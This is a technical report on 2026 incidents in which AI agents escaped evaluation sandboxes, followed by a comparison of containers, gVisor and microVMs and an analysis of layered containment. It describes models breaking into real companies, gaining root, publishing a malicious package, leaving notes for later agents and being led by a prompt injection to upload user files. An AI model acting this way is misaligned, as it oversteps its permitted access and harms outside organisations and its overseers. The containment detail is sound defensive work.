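On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers that may have exposed part of the internal system to the internet. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents gained root on the worker almost four hours later, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

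On August 27, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the Linux flaw and an Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had until August 30 to fix the Linux flaw and until September 10 to fix the Artifactory flaw. SecurityWeek knew of no other reports of anyone using the Linux flaw in an attack (*OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*).

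According to OpenAI, an agent used CVE-2026-66384 to replace a trusted container image in the proxy's cache. The flaw did not give the agents internet access, although some news coverage leaves that impression. *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) gives it a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the Linux flaw. An operator who patches in order of severity might leave such a flaw unpatched for weeks, even though it let an agent choose what software another container would run.

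### Tests run with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In three incidents, involving six runs, a model broke into a real organization's systems. All three happened in hacking exercises that Irregular had built.

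According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not have to get past any barrier to leave. Neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
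- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to go further.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

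Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but an escape rate cannot be calculated from these figures because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had an open connection.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

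In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but an operator can't count on a model to notice such a mistake and stop.

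Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. In a statement carried by The News, it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another organization's service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The model did not have to break a barrier, but it reached a network that was meant to be closed to it, so the incident counts as an escape under the definition used here.

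Google had three such incidents in May. In one, its model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials from a public repository. Google said that the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real. A news report quoted by Willison also lists OpenAI among the companies with similar incidents involving Irregular. OpenAI's July 28 update says that models accessed "a few accounts" during other evaluations but does not mention Irregular.

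Excluding OpenAI, there were eight incidents at three companies, all in tests linked to one supplier. Each company had its own models and security staff, but all three depended on that supplier to close the connection.

In another case from the same summer, AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test. This was not an escape, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

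### The public record

The table leaves out deliberate escape tests, except for the Mythos Preview case, and flaws that agents used only after they had got out.

| Date | Component | Cause | Age of the flaw | Did a fix exist? | Route out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Docker service on a test host | Misconfiguration | Not applicable | Yes, a change of settings | Service open to the test network | o1 obtained the answer to its exercise |
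| January 2026 onward | Irregular's test environments | Misconfiguration | Present by January 2026 | Yes, a change of settings | Open internet connection | Eight known incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| Reported April 2026 | Not named (Mythos Preview) | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Network limited to a few services | Email to a researcher and public posts about the exploit |
| May 26, 2026 | Artifactory | Flaw, probably latent | Unknown | OpenAI does not say | Package proxy | Internet access |
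| May 26, 2026 | OpenAI's web cache | Misconfiguration | Not applicable | Yes, tighter permissions | Permitted web access | Relay set up on Hugging Face |
| July 8–9, 2026 | Artifactory, after the rebuild | Latent flaw | Unknown | No | Package proxy | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| July 19, 2026 | Linux kernel | Known but unpatched flaw | 3 years 9 months | Yes, for 15 days | From a container to its host | Root on a worker machine |

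Most of these cases were due to service software or configuration. One involved the Linux kernel, and none is known to have involved a flaw in a hypervisor. This is only weak evidence that hypervisors are safe, because an agent with an open connection or a vulnerable proxy has no reason to attack the hypervisor, and models have escaped from virtual machines when testers told them to. But the cases do suggest that replacing containers with virtual machines would have prevented few of these incidents unless the operator had also controlled outbound connections.

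The age of the code is well documented only in the kernel case, because kernel developers publish the history of their code. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether the agents got out through old or new code. The token flaw of June 26 was in an old function of Artifactory, but OpenAI gives no date for it either.

Much of this record depends on what companies chose to look for and publish. Willison notes that Google knew about its incidents in July but did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Meta's confirmation followed a report by The Information, according to Fortune (2026). The victims are not a reliable source either. When Anthropic contacted the organizations in its first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

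Searches of old transcripts can also miss escapes. Anthropic's widest search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, so it could easily have missed an agent that broke into its host and went no further. One monitor that Anthropic tested afterward failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also examined recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes and found that models had exploited various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It has not listed the misconfigurations.

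The number of unpublished cases may be large. The Decoder reported that METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Some of these may not have been escapes. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

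## Choosing between containers, userspace kernels and virtual machines

Most of these agents got out through a network service, but an operator still has to decide what the agent's programs run on. This choice varies between AI companies and even between one company's products. *How we contain Claude across products* describes three choices Anthropic has made. Claude runs code for claude.ai users in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer, where operating-system rules limit the files and networks it can use. Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, launched with a full virtual machine because most of its users cannot judge whether a command is safe to approve. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself.

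Those products mostly face ordinary work and outside attackers. If the model itself may attack the sandbox, the choice depends mainly on how much host code the model can reach, and then on speed, compatibility and hardware support.

### Five products on one server

The most detailed public comparison is the 2026 study by Andronchik and Lokhmakov. They ran five sandbox products on one physical server, each with its default settings. They examined how much of the host a guest can reach, what the guest can learn about the host, which extra protections an operator can add, published flaws, the speed of patches, and automated testing. Their threat model is a single operator running hostile code on its own machines, so it excludes attacks between customers, leaks through the processor, and attacks on orchestration software.

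| Product | Isolation software | Host system calls the filter allows | Risk categories reachable, of 14 | Checks that revealed host details, of 28 | Protections an operator cannot add without changing the source code, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker | 55 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 84 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Has a filter, size unknown | 12 | 1 | 0 |
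| microsandbox | libkrun | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona | runc | No filter | 11 | 10 | 5 |

For Firecracker and gVisor, the filter applies to the isolation program itself. A guest that took over Firecracker could still make only 55 of the more than 400 kinds of request to the host kernel. Docker's standard filter for containers allows 361 without conditions. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode, which turns that filter off, so its results show a container with weak settings. A carefully configured container would do better in most columns but would still share the host's kernel.

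The 14 risk categories are kernel features that attackers have used, such as user namespaces and io_uring, a fast interface for input and output. The test programs ran inside each sandbox, so in a microVM they tested the guest's kernel, not the host's. Microsandbox and Daytona both scored 11, but only Daytona's score describes the host's kernel, so the total score is a poor way to compare a container with a virtual machine.

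The study's individual results are more useful. In arrakis, an ordinary program in the guest could open KVM's device file, which would have let it start its own virtual machines. This feature, nested virtualization, is involved in Januscape, Zapscape and the KVM flaw published in November, all disclosed after the study. An operator who checked only whether the product used a microVM would have missed this exposure.

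The leaks help an attacker choose an exploit. Daytona's guest could read the host's exact kernel version, processor microcode version and disk serial numbers. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware model, which are less useful for an attack.

### Published flaws and automated testing

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the flaws published in the two years to May 20, 2026, and looked for public evidence of fuzzing.

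| Isolation software | Published flaws | Flaws that could contribute to an escape | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 fuzzing programs, which the project's automatic checks compile but do not run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| runc | 4 | 4 | 2 fuzzing programs on Google's OSS-Fuzz service |

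Nobody had published a complete escape using either Firecracker flaw. One let a guest write outside the permitted memory of a simulated device. The other was in the jailer, the program that confines Firecracker on the host, and could be used to overwrite host files.

Cloud Hypervisor's worst flaw was in its simulated disk. One of the 18 fuzzing programs covers that disk, but the automatic checks never ran that program, so they could not have found the flaw. A member of the security team of Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation, reported it after a manual audit. Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker privately, so "none" in the table means only that outsiders cannot check.

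Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine these results into an overall ranking because operators have different priorities and no common unit relates a leaked serial number to a late patch. Libkrun has no published flaws, but this may reflect missing evidence, since it has no public fuzzing and the study found no academic work on it. The measurements can also conflict. Firecracker had the strictest filter, yet both of its flaws were relevant to escape, because a filter limits which host code an attacker can reach but does not remove bugs from that code. The team has yet to examine seven aspects of configuration, including network controls and the handling of secrets, and warns that the results could reverse a ranking made now.

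They judge each concern separately. For resistance to escape, only gVisor qualified without reservations. The microVM products all qualified with reservations, and Daytona failed.

Januscape and PwnEscape (the flaw found in Vercel's challenge) later showed that a guest can escape a microVM through a flaw in the host kernel, without a bug in the virtual machine monitor. The study had assumed that such an escape would require flaws in both. Counting only the two flaws listed for Firecracker therefore understates the risk of a Firecracker sandbox, which also depends on KVM and the host's network code.

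### What each design gives up

A container starts quickly, runs almost any Linux program and adds little overhead, but the operator relies on one kernel both to serve hostile programs and to confine them. Copy Fail shows another problem with sharing a kernel. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, explains that the flaw let an attacker change in-memory copies of files that all containers on a host share. One container could therefore affect another's files without changing them on disk. Srnka's company sells Firecracker sandboxes, but the technical point is sound. E2B had also left the vulnerable feature out of its guest kernels. An operator can remove a feature from a guest kernel without affecting anything else on the host, which is much harder with a kernel that many workloads share.

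gVisor gives up some speed. Each system call takes a detour through the Sentry, so the cost depends on how often a program makes them. gVisor's *Performance Guide* gives the example of Redis, a data store that does little computation between requests and so slows down noticeably on small operations. File access usually suffers most and networking second, gVisor says elsewhere. The published benchmarks are out of date, though. In an August 2026 exchange between Junior and Koopmans (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Koopmans said that the guide was about six years old. Junior had measured gVisor as faster than runc in a disk test, even after turning off two file-system features. An operator should time the actual workload instead of relying on the guide.

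For many agents, the delay is too small to notice. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts gVisor's extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. The same agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model to respond.

Compatibility can be a bigger problem for an evaluation. According to gVisor's *Applications*, programs inside gVisor cannot mount ordinary disk file systems or use KVM. Firewall rules work only in part, and io_uring is off by default. Most programs in common languages run normally because they fall back on other system calls. But *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a lighter sandbox, warns that build tools may have trouble if they rely on subtle details of system calls. A build that fails for this reason will wrongly lower the model's score. The operator can catch such cases before the evaluation by running a known correct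 solution to every task inside gVisor.

gVisor's developers say that an attacker would need to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. That argument covers the normal route through system calls. It doesn't cover leaks through the processor, or a flaw in the container software above gVisor that starts a container without it, both of which gVisor lists as outside its protection. Operators can also choose how gVisor intercepts calls. The default method, Systrap, needs no virtualization hardware. The alternative uses KVM, which is usually faster on a physical machine but adds KVM to the trusted computing base.

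A microVM runs a full Linux kernel, so it has few compatibility problems. Its other drawbacks depend on the product. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* compares the two types of sandbox in Google's Kubernetes service. The microVM type uses Cloud Hypervisor and Kata Containers, software that runs containers inside virtual machines.

| Property | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Under 200 milliseconds | About 1 to 2 seconds |
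| Fixed overhead | Low, varies with the workload | A quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory |
| GPUs | Some models | None |
| Requirement for the machine | Most types | Nested virtualization |

At those rates, 1,000 microVMs would use 250 processor cores and about 127 GiB of memory before doing any work. Other microVMs start faster. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives Firecracker's boot time as a few hundred milliseconds at most. The system uses Firecracker because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

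Firecracker is small partly because it leaves work to the host. According to the summary of *Firecracker*, Linux does jobs such as disk access, process scheduling, memory management and virtual network interfaces. Firecracker itself handles the simulated devices and limits how fast a guest can use them, so that one guest cannot take too much of the host's processor time. Cloud Hypervisor has more features and so has more code to attack. For instance, it can read several disk image formats, including one in which an image can refer to another file for part of its contents. One of Cloud Hypervisor's two recent flaws let a guest abuse this feature to obtain data from the host.

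A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine already, so running microVMs on it requires nested virtualization, the feature behind several of the 2026 KVM flaws. An agent that escaped from its microVM onto the server could then use nested virtualization to attack the provider's hypervisor, if that hypervisor had similar flaws. Renting whole physical machines avoids this risk, as does using gVisor with Systrap.

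Virtual machines also make agents harder to monitor. When companies tried Claude Cowork, their security software could detect only a single virtual-machine process, not the activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by recording every command before it enters the virtual machine.

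### What memory-safe languages remove

Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun are written in Rust, and gVisor and runc in Go. Both languages stop a program from reading or writing past the end of an array and from using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler prevents the second error with rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory, while Go releases memory automatically once nothing refers to it. Unlike Go, Rust also prevents data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one changes it.

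Neither language can tell that a program has followed a link to the wrong file or granted a permission by mistake. The 11 flaws that Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted show how much this leaves:

- In the Go programs, none of the seven flaws was a memory error. The four in runc came from how it handles files and mounts while setting up a container. Two in gVisor came from weak random numbers in its network code, and the third from mishandled file permissions.
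- In the Rust monitors, two of the four flaws were memory errors. The other two were the link-handling mistake in Firecracker's jailer and the disk-image feature in Cloud Hypervisor.

Nine of the 11 flaws were mistakes that a memory-safe language does not prevent. Eleven is too few to compare Rust with Go, and monitors also have to do things that are hard to make safe in any language.

To read a disk without waiting, a virtual machine monitor gives the host kernel the address of a buffer, and the kernel fills the buffer later while the monitor does other work. The compiler can't check that the buffer will still exist by then, because it has no information about what the kernel will do. Cloud Hypervisor had a memory error in this kind of code, in its simulated disk. According to its security advisory, an attacker could develop the error into a full escape. The flaw that Claude Mythos Preview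 found in an unnamed monitor was also a memory error, in a section where the programmers had switched off the safety checks.

Rewriting a monitor in Rust also leaves the code beneath it unchanged, so it would not have stopped PwnEscape or Januscape. KVM and Linux's network code are almost entirely in C, and Linux as a whole had about 3,500 published flaws in the period when the five isolation programs had 11. That ratio exaggerates the difference in quality, because the kernel is far larger and its developers assign CVE numbers freely.

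A memory-safe monitor is still the better choice when the alternatives are otherwise similar. Reviewers should check its unsafe sections, the buffers it shares with the kernel, and how it handles files. A system-call filter and a jailer around the monitor limit the damage from mistakes the language doesn't prevent.

### Sandboxes with a GPU

A program uses a GPU by sending commands to a driver, which normally runs inside the kernel. The driver passes work to the GPU, which runs its own software, called firmware. The GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. A GPU that misuses this access could reach the host's memory. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict each device to certain areas of memory, if the operator has enabled and configured it correctly.

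In an ordinary container, a program sends GPU commands straight to the host's driver. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* counts four closed-source NVIDIA modules in the host kernel, present even on machines in the cluster that never run a GPU job. Edera sells competing isolation software, so its warning is partly marketing, but an operator can easily check which modules are loaded. Machines that only run sandboxes without GPUs don't need these drivers.

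An attacker could exploit NVIDIAScape, a 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, with only a three-line file of container build instructions. Huici gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. vCluster's *NVIDIAScape* notes that the attack depends on running a specially prepared container image. Even a laboratory that builds all its own images should have the host verify each image's cryptographic fingerprint before starting it, because OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted image in a package proxy's cache.

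gVisor supports GPUs by relaying the program's commands to the host's driver. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design, states that isolating GPU workloads from one another beyond what the driver and hardware provide was not a goal. When a user asked about direct memory access on machines without an IOMMU, Liu (2023) replied that gVisor adds no hardware isolation to what NVIDIA's kernel driver sets up. gVisor still protects the rest of the host kernel, but the argument that an attacker needs two separate exploits is much weaker here. A single flaw in the NVIDIA driver might be enough if an attacker can trigger it with commands that gVisor relays.

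Google Cloud warns customers that gVisor does not mitigate every flaw in the NVIDIA driver. For GPU programs running in gVisor, it supports only those that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computation, on certain GPU models and driver versions. It also tells customers not to let sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other.

A Linux feature called VFIO can give a virtual machine a whole GPU. The GPU's normal driver then runs in the guest's kernel instead of the host's, so a flaw in it gives an attacker control of only the guest. The host still depends on VFIO, the IOMMU and the GPU's firmware to contain a guest that controls the hardware directly. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes this feature for Docker's sandboxes, where it is still experimental and needs a GPU that nothing else uses. The next guest will get the same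 physical GPU, so the operator should reset it and check its firmware between uses.

NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* combines this approach with confidential computing, which encrypts a guest's memory to protect its data from the host. This encryption does little to protect the host from a hostile guest, and it could hinder monitoring because the operator can no longer inspect the guest's memory from outside.

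| Arrangement | Where the GPU driver runs | Main remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | The whole host kernel, the driver and the container toolkit |
| gVisor | Host kernel | Driver commands that gVisor relays |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Guest kernel | GPU firmware, VFIO, the IOMMU, KVM and the monitor |

Of the three, virtual machines provide the strongest isolation in theory, because they keep the largest piece of GPU software away from the host kernel. No published comparison has tested that ranking.

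### A short coding evaluation without a GPU

Suppose a laboratory wants to run 1,000 coding tasks of about ten minutes each on its own physical servers. The agent has root access in its sandbox and may try to escape.

A container alone is a poor choice because OpenAI's search produced root exploits for Linux so cheaply. gVisor and Firecracker are both reasonable, but Firecracker is probably the better fit for coding tasks, which often compile software, handle many small files and depend on normal Linux behavior. Even if Firecracker took two seconds to start, that would add only 0.3% to a ten-minute task. In the Trail of Bits test, the model escaped from QEMU but not from Firecracker, which is weak evidence in Firecracker's favor.

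The laboratory should start a new microVM for each task and destroy it afterward. It should turn off nested virtualization on the host, leave unneeded features out of the guest kernel, and keep Firecracker's filter and jailer on. Where possible, it should include each task's packages in the disk image so that the agent needs no package proxy.

The microVM then may not need a network card. Firecracker offers vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, and *Tracekit Box* uses it to give the guest only the connections that the host chooses. Without a network card, the guest cannot send packets into the host network code that contained PwnEscape. Vsock has had bugs too, including a memory error in Firecracker's implementation before 2021, but it exposes less code than a full network connection.

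If the laboratory has only rented virtual machines, gVisor with Systrap is the better choice because it avoids nested virtualization. Any tasks that fail under gVisor can run on a small group of physical machines.

### A training run across many machines

Suppose the laboratory is training a model on hundreds of GPU machines, and the model practices by running commands. The training program needs the GPUs and fast connections between machines. The laboratory's own staff wrote it, so it needs containing less than the commands the model runs.

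The laboratory can therefore keep the training program on the GPU machines and send the model's commands to separate machines without GPUs, each running microVMs like those in the coding evaluation. The agent then cannot directly exploit a flaw in a GPU driver. Only text and test results return to the GPU machines, but the program that reads them becomes part of the attack surface, so it should accept only a simple format.

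If the agent itself needs a GPU and one machine is enough, the laboratory can use a virtual machine with its own GPUs on a server that runs nothing else. On cloud services such as Google's, where microVMs do not support GPUs, it can use gVisor instead.

The hardest case is an agent whose job runs across many GPU machines. Such jobs usually rely on RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory directly over the network. Google Cloud does not support RDMA in its gVisor sandboxes, so neither of its sandbox types can run this job as designed. The laboratory could accept slower networking. If it doesn't, it should assume that the agent can gain root on every machine in the job and treat the whole group of machines as the guest.

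The boundary then consists of the network switches, firewalls and storage around the group. The machines should hold no credentials that work elsewhere, receive only copies of the data they need, and use storage servers separate from those that hold other projects' data. The drivers that connect storage to a cluster need particular care because they often run outside the sandbox with high privileges. Google Cloud recommends confining these drivers in containers with as few permissions as possible.

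No other job can share these machines, and staff have to wipe them and check their firmware before reusing them. This is expensive, so the laboratory should reserve the arrangement for tasks that need several GPU machines. It will also have to run its own escape tests, since SandboxEscapeBench covers only containers and Vercel's challenge tested Firecracker, which has no GPU support.

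## Adding layers and checking whether they fail together

Attackers have escaped from containers, QEMU and Firecracker, so an operator who needs a low risk of escape has to combine barriers. The extra barriers help less if one fault can defeat several of them.

### The arithmetic of layers

In an illustrative sandbox with three layers, a model has a 0.1 probability of defeating each layer. If the layers fail independently, the model gets through all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

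Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from one cause that all three share, such as a flaw in a kernel they all run on. That cause has a probability of 0.02 and defeats every layer at once. Each layer also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.08, and the chance that all three fail this way is 0.08³, or about 0.0005. The total chance that all three fail is about 0.0205, roughly twenty times the first answer.

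Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the method is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from the shared cause. For *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*:

chance that every layer fails ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Layers | No shared cause | β = 0.02 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0116 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0029 | 0.0205 |
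| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0200 |

With β at 0.2, a fourth layer lowers the risk by only about 2%. Keeping three layers and halving β lowers the risk by almost half, to 0.0107.

The nuclear industry did much of the early work on these failures, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline to a 1975 study of reactor safety. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute the beta-factor model's popularity to IEC 61508, a safety standard that covers it. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives an example with two disks that hold the same data. Each disk fails at a rate of 0.017 per year, and 8% of the failures come from overheating, which destroys both disks. Overheating therefore destroys the data at a rate of about 0.0014 per year. The chance that both disks fail separately in the same year is about 0.0002, so overheating accounts for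 most of the risk of losing the data.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes a shared cause defeats every component in the group, but a real flaw might defeat only two of three layers. The model also comes from the study of parts that break by chance, whereas an agent may deliberately look for a shared cause because it saves work. Too few escapes are public to estimate β for any sandbox, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating a risk.

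### Repeated attempts by one model

Layers that share no component can still fail together, because a skilled attacker is more likely to defeat each of them. Suppose nine models in ten would defeat each layer with probability 0.05, and the tenth with probability 0.55. The average is still 0.1 per layer, but a model picked at random gets through all three layers with probability 0.017, almost entirely because of the skilled one. An operator should therefore use figures measured with the strongest model the sandbox will hold.

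The overall chance of success across repeated attempts is hard to calculate for a similar reason. If a model has a 10% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If the 10% is instead the chance that the model can find a method that always works, its chance after 20 attempts is still 10%. Most real cases probably fall between these two.

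Anthropic's published figures show the effect for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts, even though the attackers adapted as they went. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate within 100 attempts would have been 9.5%.

Repeated attempts can also be more dangerous than independent draws if agents can save their progress. In the three-layer example without a shared cause, an agent that has to start over each time needs 1,000 attempts on average, while one that can resume from the last layer it beat needs about 30. OpenAI's agents saved progress when they left a stolen signing key in a shared cache. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case from a July 2026 test, in which an agent left public messages on GitHub,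 a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Destroying each sandbox after its task prevents this only if the operator also clears the caches and storage that sandboxes share and blocks outside sites where agents could leave notes.

### Finding shared causes in a design

In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022), Shorthill, Bao and colleagues adapted the model to software in digital control systems. They write that a common-cause failure needs a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, something that exposes two or more components to that cause. In a sandbox, the cause might be a kernel flaw, and the coupling might be that several barriers run on that kernel. An operator who can't find the flaw can still remove the coupling by moving one of the barriers off that kernel.

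The incidents and tests of 2026 suggest where to look:

- **One host kernel.** Vercel enforces its firewall on the host, where code in the microVM cannot switch it off. But the firewall and the microVM both depend on the host's kernel. PwnEscape gave a researcher root on a laboratory host, and an attacker with root there could disable the firewall too.
- **One network stack.** If the sandbox hosts, the package proxy and the gateway all run the same Linux release, one flaw in its packet-handling code may work against each of them.
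- **One vendor.** ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the outside testing firm in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.
- **One service or set of credentials.** Artifactory, which many sandboxes reached with the same credentials, was both the agents' message board and their way onto the internet, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts.
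- **One processor.** A leak through the processor can expose secrets belonging to the host or another guest, whatever software separates them.
- **One configuration.** Anthropic concluded after its own incidents that it had largely relied on a single layer, the settings of the test environment.

An architecture diagram usually shows services and their connections but not what the services run on, so it omits most shared causes of failure. An operator can add them in four steps.

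1. Mark every barrier between the agent and the outside. Beside each one, write the physical machine, the kernel version, the supplier and the accounts that can change its settings.
2. Draw every connection, including package downloads, name lookups, logs, storage and management traffic.
3. Assume that the agent controls one component, and cross out every barrier that depends on it. Repeat this for each component.
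4. For each component, check whether the agent now has an open path to the outside. If it does, move a barrier off that component or add one that doesn't depend on it.

The table below applies the third step to a container in a microVM, with a firewall on the host and a package proxy on another machine.

| Component the agent controls | Container | MicroVM | Host firewall | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
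| Guest kernel | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Host kernel | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Proxy software | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| System that sets up all four | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An agent that controls the proxy can reach the internet even though three barriers remain intact, because the firewall allows traffic to the proxy. The probabilities of defeating each barrier can be multiplied only if the agent has to defeat all of them on the same path. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five barriers for its agent sandboxes: hypervisor, network, Docker Engine, workspace and credential proxy. These mostly guard different routes, so multiplying their five probabilities would be a mistake.

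The system that sets up the sandboxes is easy to overlook. METR runs its evaluations on a platform called Hawk, where a program called the runner starts each evaluation and calls the model. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that a compromised runner with enough permissions could still change the sandboxes' network policies.

### What each layer stops

A system-call filter protected some operators from Copy Fail, but such filters depend on the kernel that enforces them. An agent that has taken over the guest kernel can ignore filters inside the guest, so the host's filter on the virtual machine monitor matters more.

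A container inside a virtual machine forces the agent to take over the guest kernel first. Since root exploits for Linux are now easy to obtain, this adds little beyond a delay and some chance of detection.

Outbound network control limits which destinations a sandbox can reach. It would have stopped most of the public incidents, but every permitted destination is a possible way out. GitLab (2026) points out that any system that runs code behind a list of permitted destinations, including an ordinary machine that builds and tests software, has the same structure as OpenAI's sandboxes.

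Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed traffic to them. Someone showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. In response, Anthropic now assumes that allowing a domain allows every function available there, and a second proxy rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. That proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so it is probably a weaker defense against an agent with root access to that machine.

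A proxy can also leak information inward. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal proxies to language models. The agent identified AISI from domain names in its network settings and worked out a staff member's full name from a username. It also reconstructed a history of AISI's research from more than a thousand model names returned by a single request. When AISI added another proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it. The agent did not escape, but it gained the kind of knowledge an agent would need to plan an escape.

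Some traffic never passes through the sandbox's network rules. METR warns that a model provider's web search and code execution tools run on the provider's machines, so enabling them effectively grants network access. Similarly, Inspect's network block covers only processes inside the container, so custom tools that run in the evaluation program can still use the internet.

A sandbox on its own physical machine doesn't share a host kernel, hypervisor or processor with other work. It still shares switches, storage, management systems and staff accounts. At Hugging Face, agents spread from one worker to several clusters, so separate hardware helps little if a machine holds credentials for the others.

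Keeping credentials out of the sandbox limits what an agent gains if another layer fails. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a single-session token that Anthropic can cancel separately. Vercel's firewall can add credentials to permitted requests as they leave, so the secret never enters the microVM. An agent can't steal a credential handled this way but can still misuse it through the firewall, so the credential should carry as few rights as possible.

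A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, for example an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An inward link lets staff deliver tasks and packages without carrying anything back. An outward link can carry logs to a store that the agent cannot alter, though an agent could hide data in the logs. Normal downloads need replies, so they don't work over either link, and staff have to push complete copies across. The hardware guarantees only the direction of the data, so the software that reads what arrives is still part of the attack surface.

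Full disconnection, often called an air gap, removes the network path. According to AISI, Inspect can run on a disconnected machine if staff have already loaded every container image and, for some installations, a set of sandbox tools. A missing image stops the evaluation before it starts. The model must also run locally, and outside testers rarely have the weights, so this option is mostly open to developers and to anyone testing open-weight models.

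### What published safeguards specify

AISI describes its sandboxing toolkit as having three plugins: Docker Compose for simple cases, Kubernetes for larger ones, and Proxmox, which provides virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. An accompanying protocol helps technical leads and the senior staff responsible choose a level of containment for each test. The Engineering Playbook that AISI released in June 2026 keeps the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

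Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the agent has no direct control over Inspect. AISI acknowledged that an agent might use the output it returns to attack Inspect's code.

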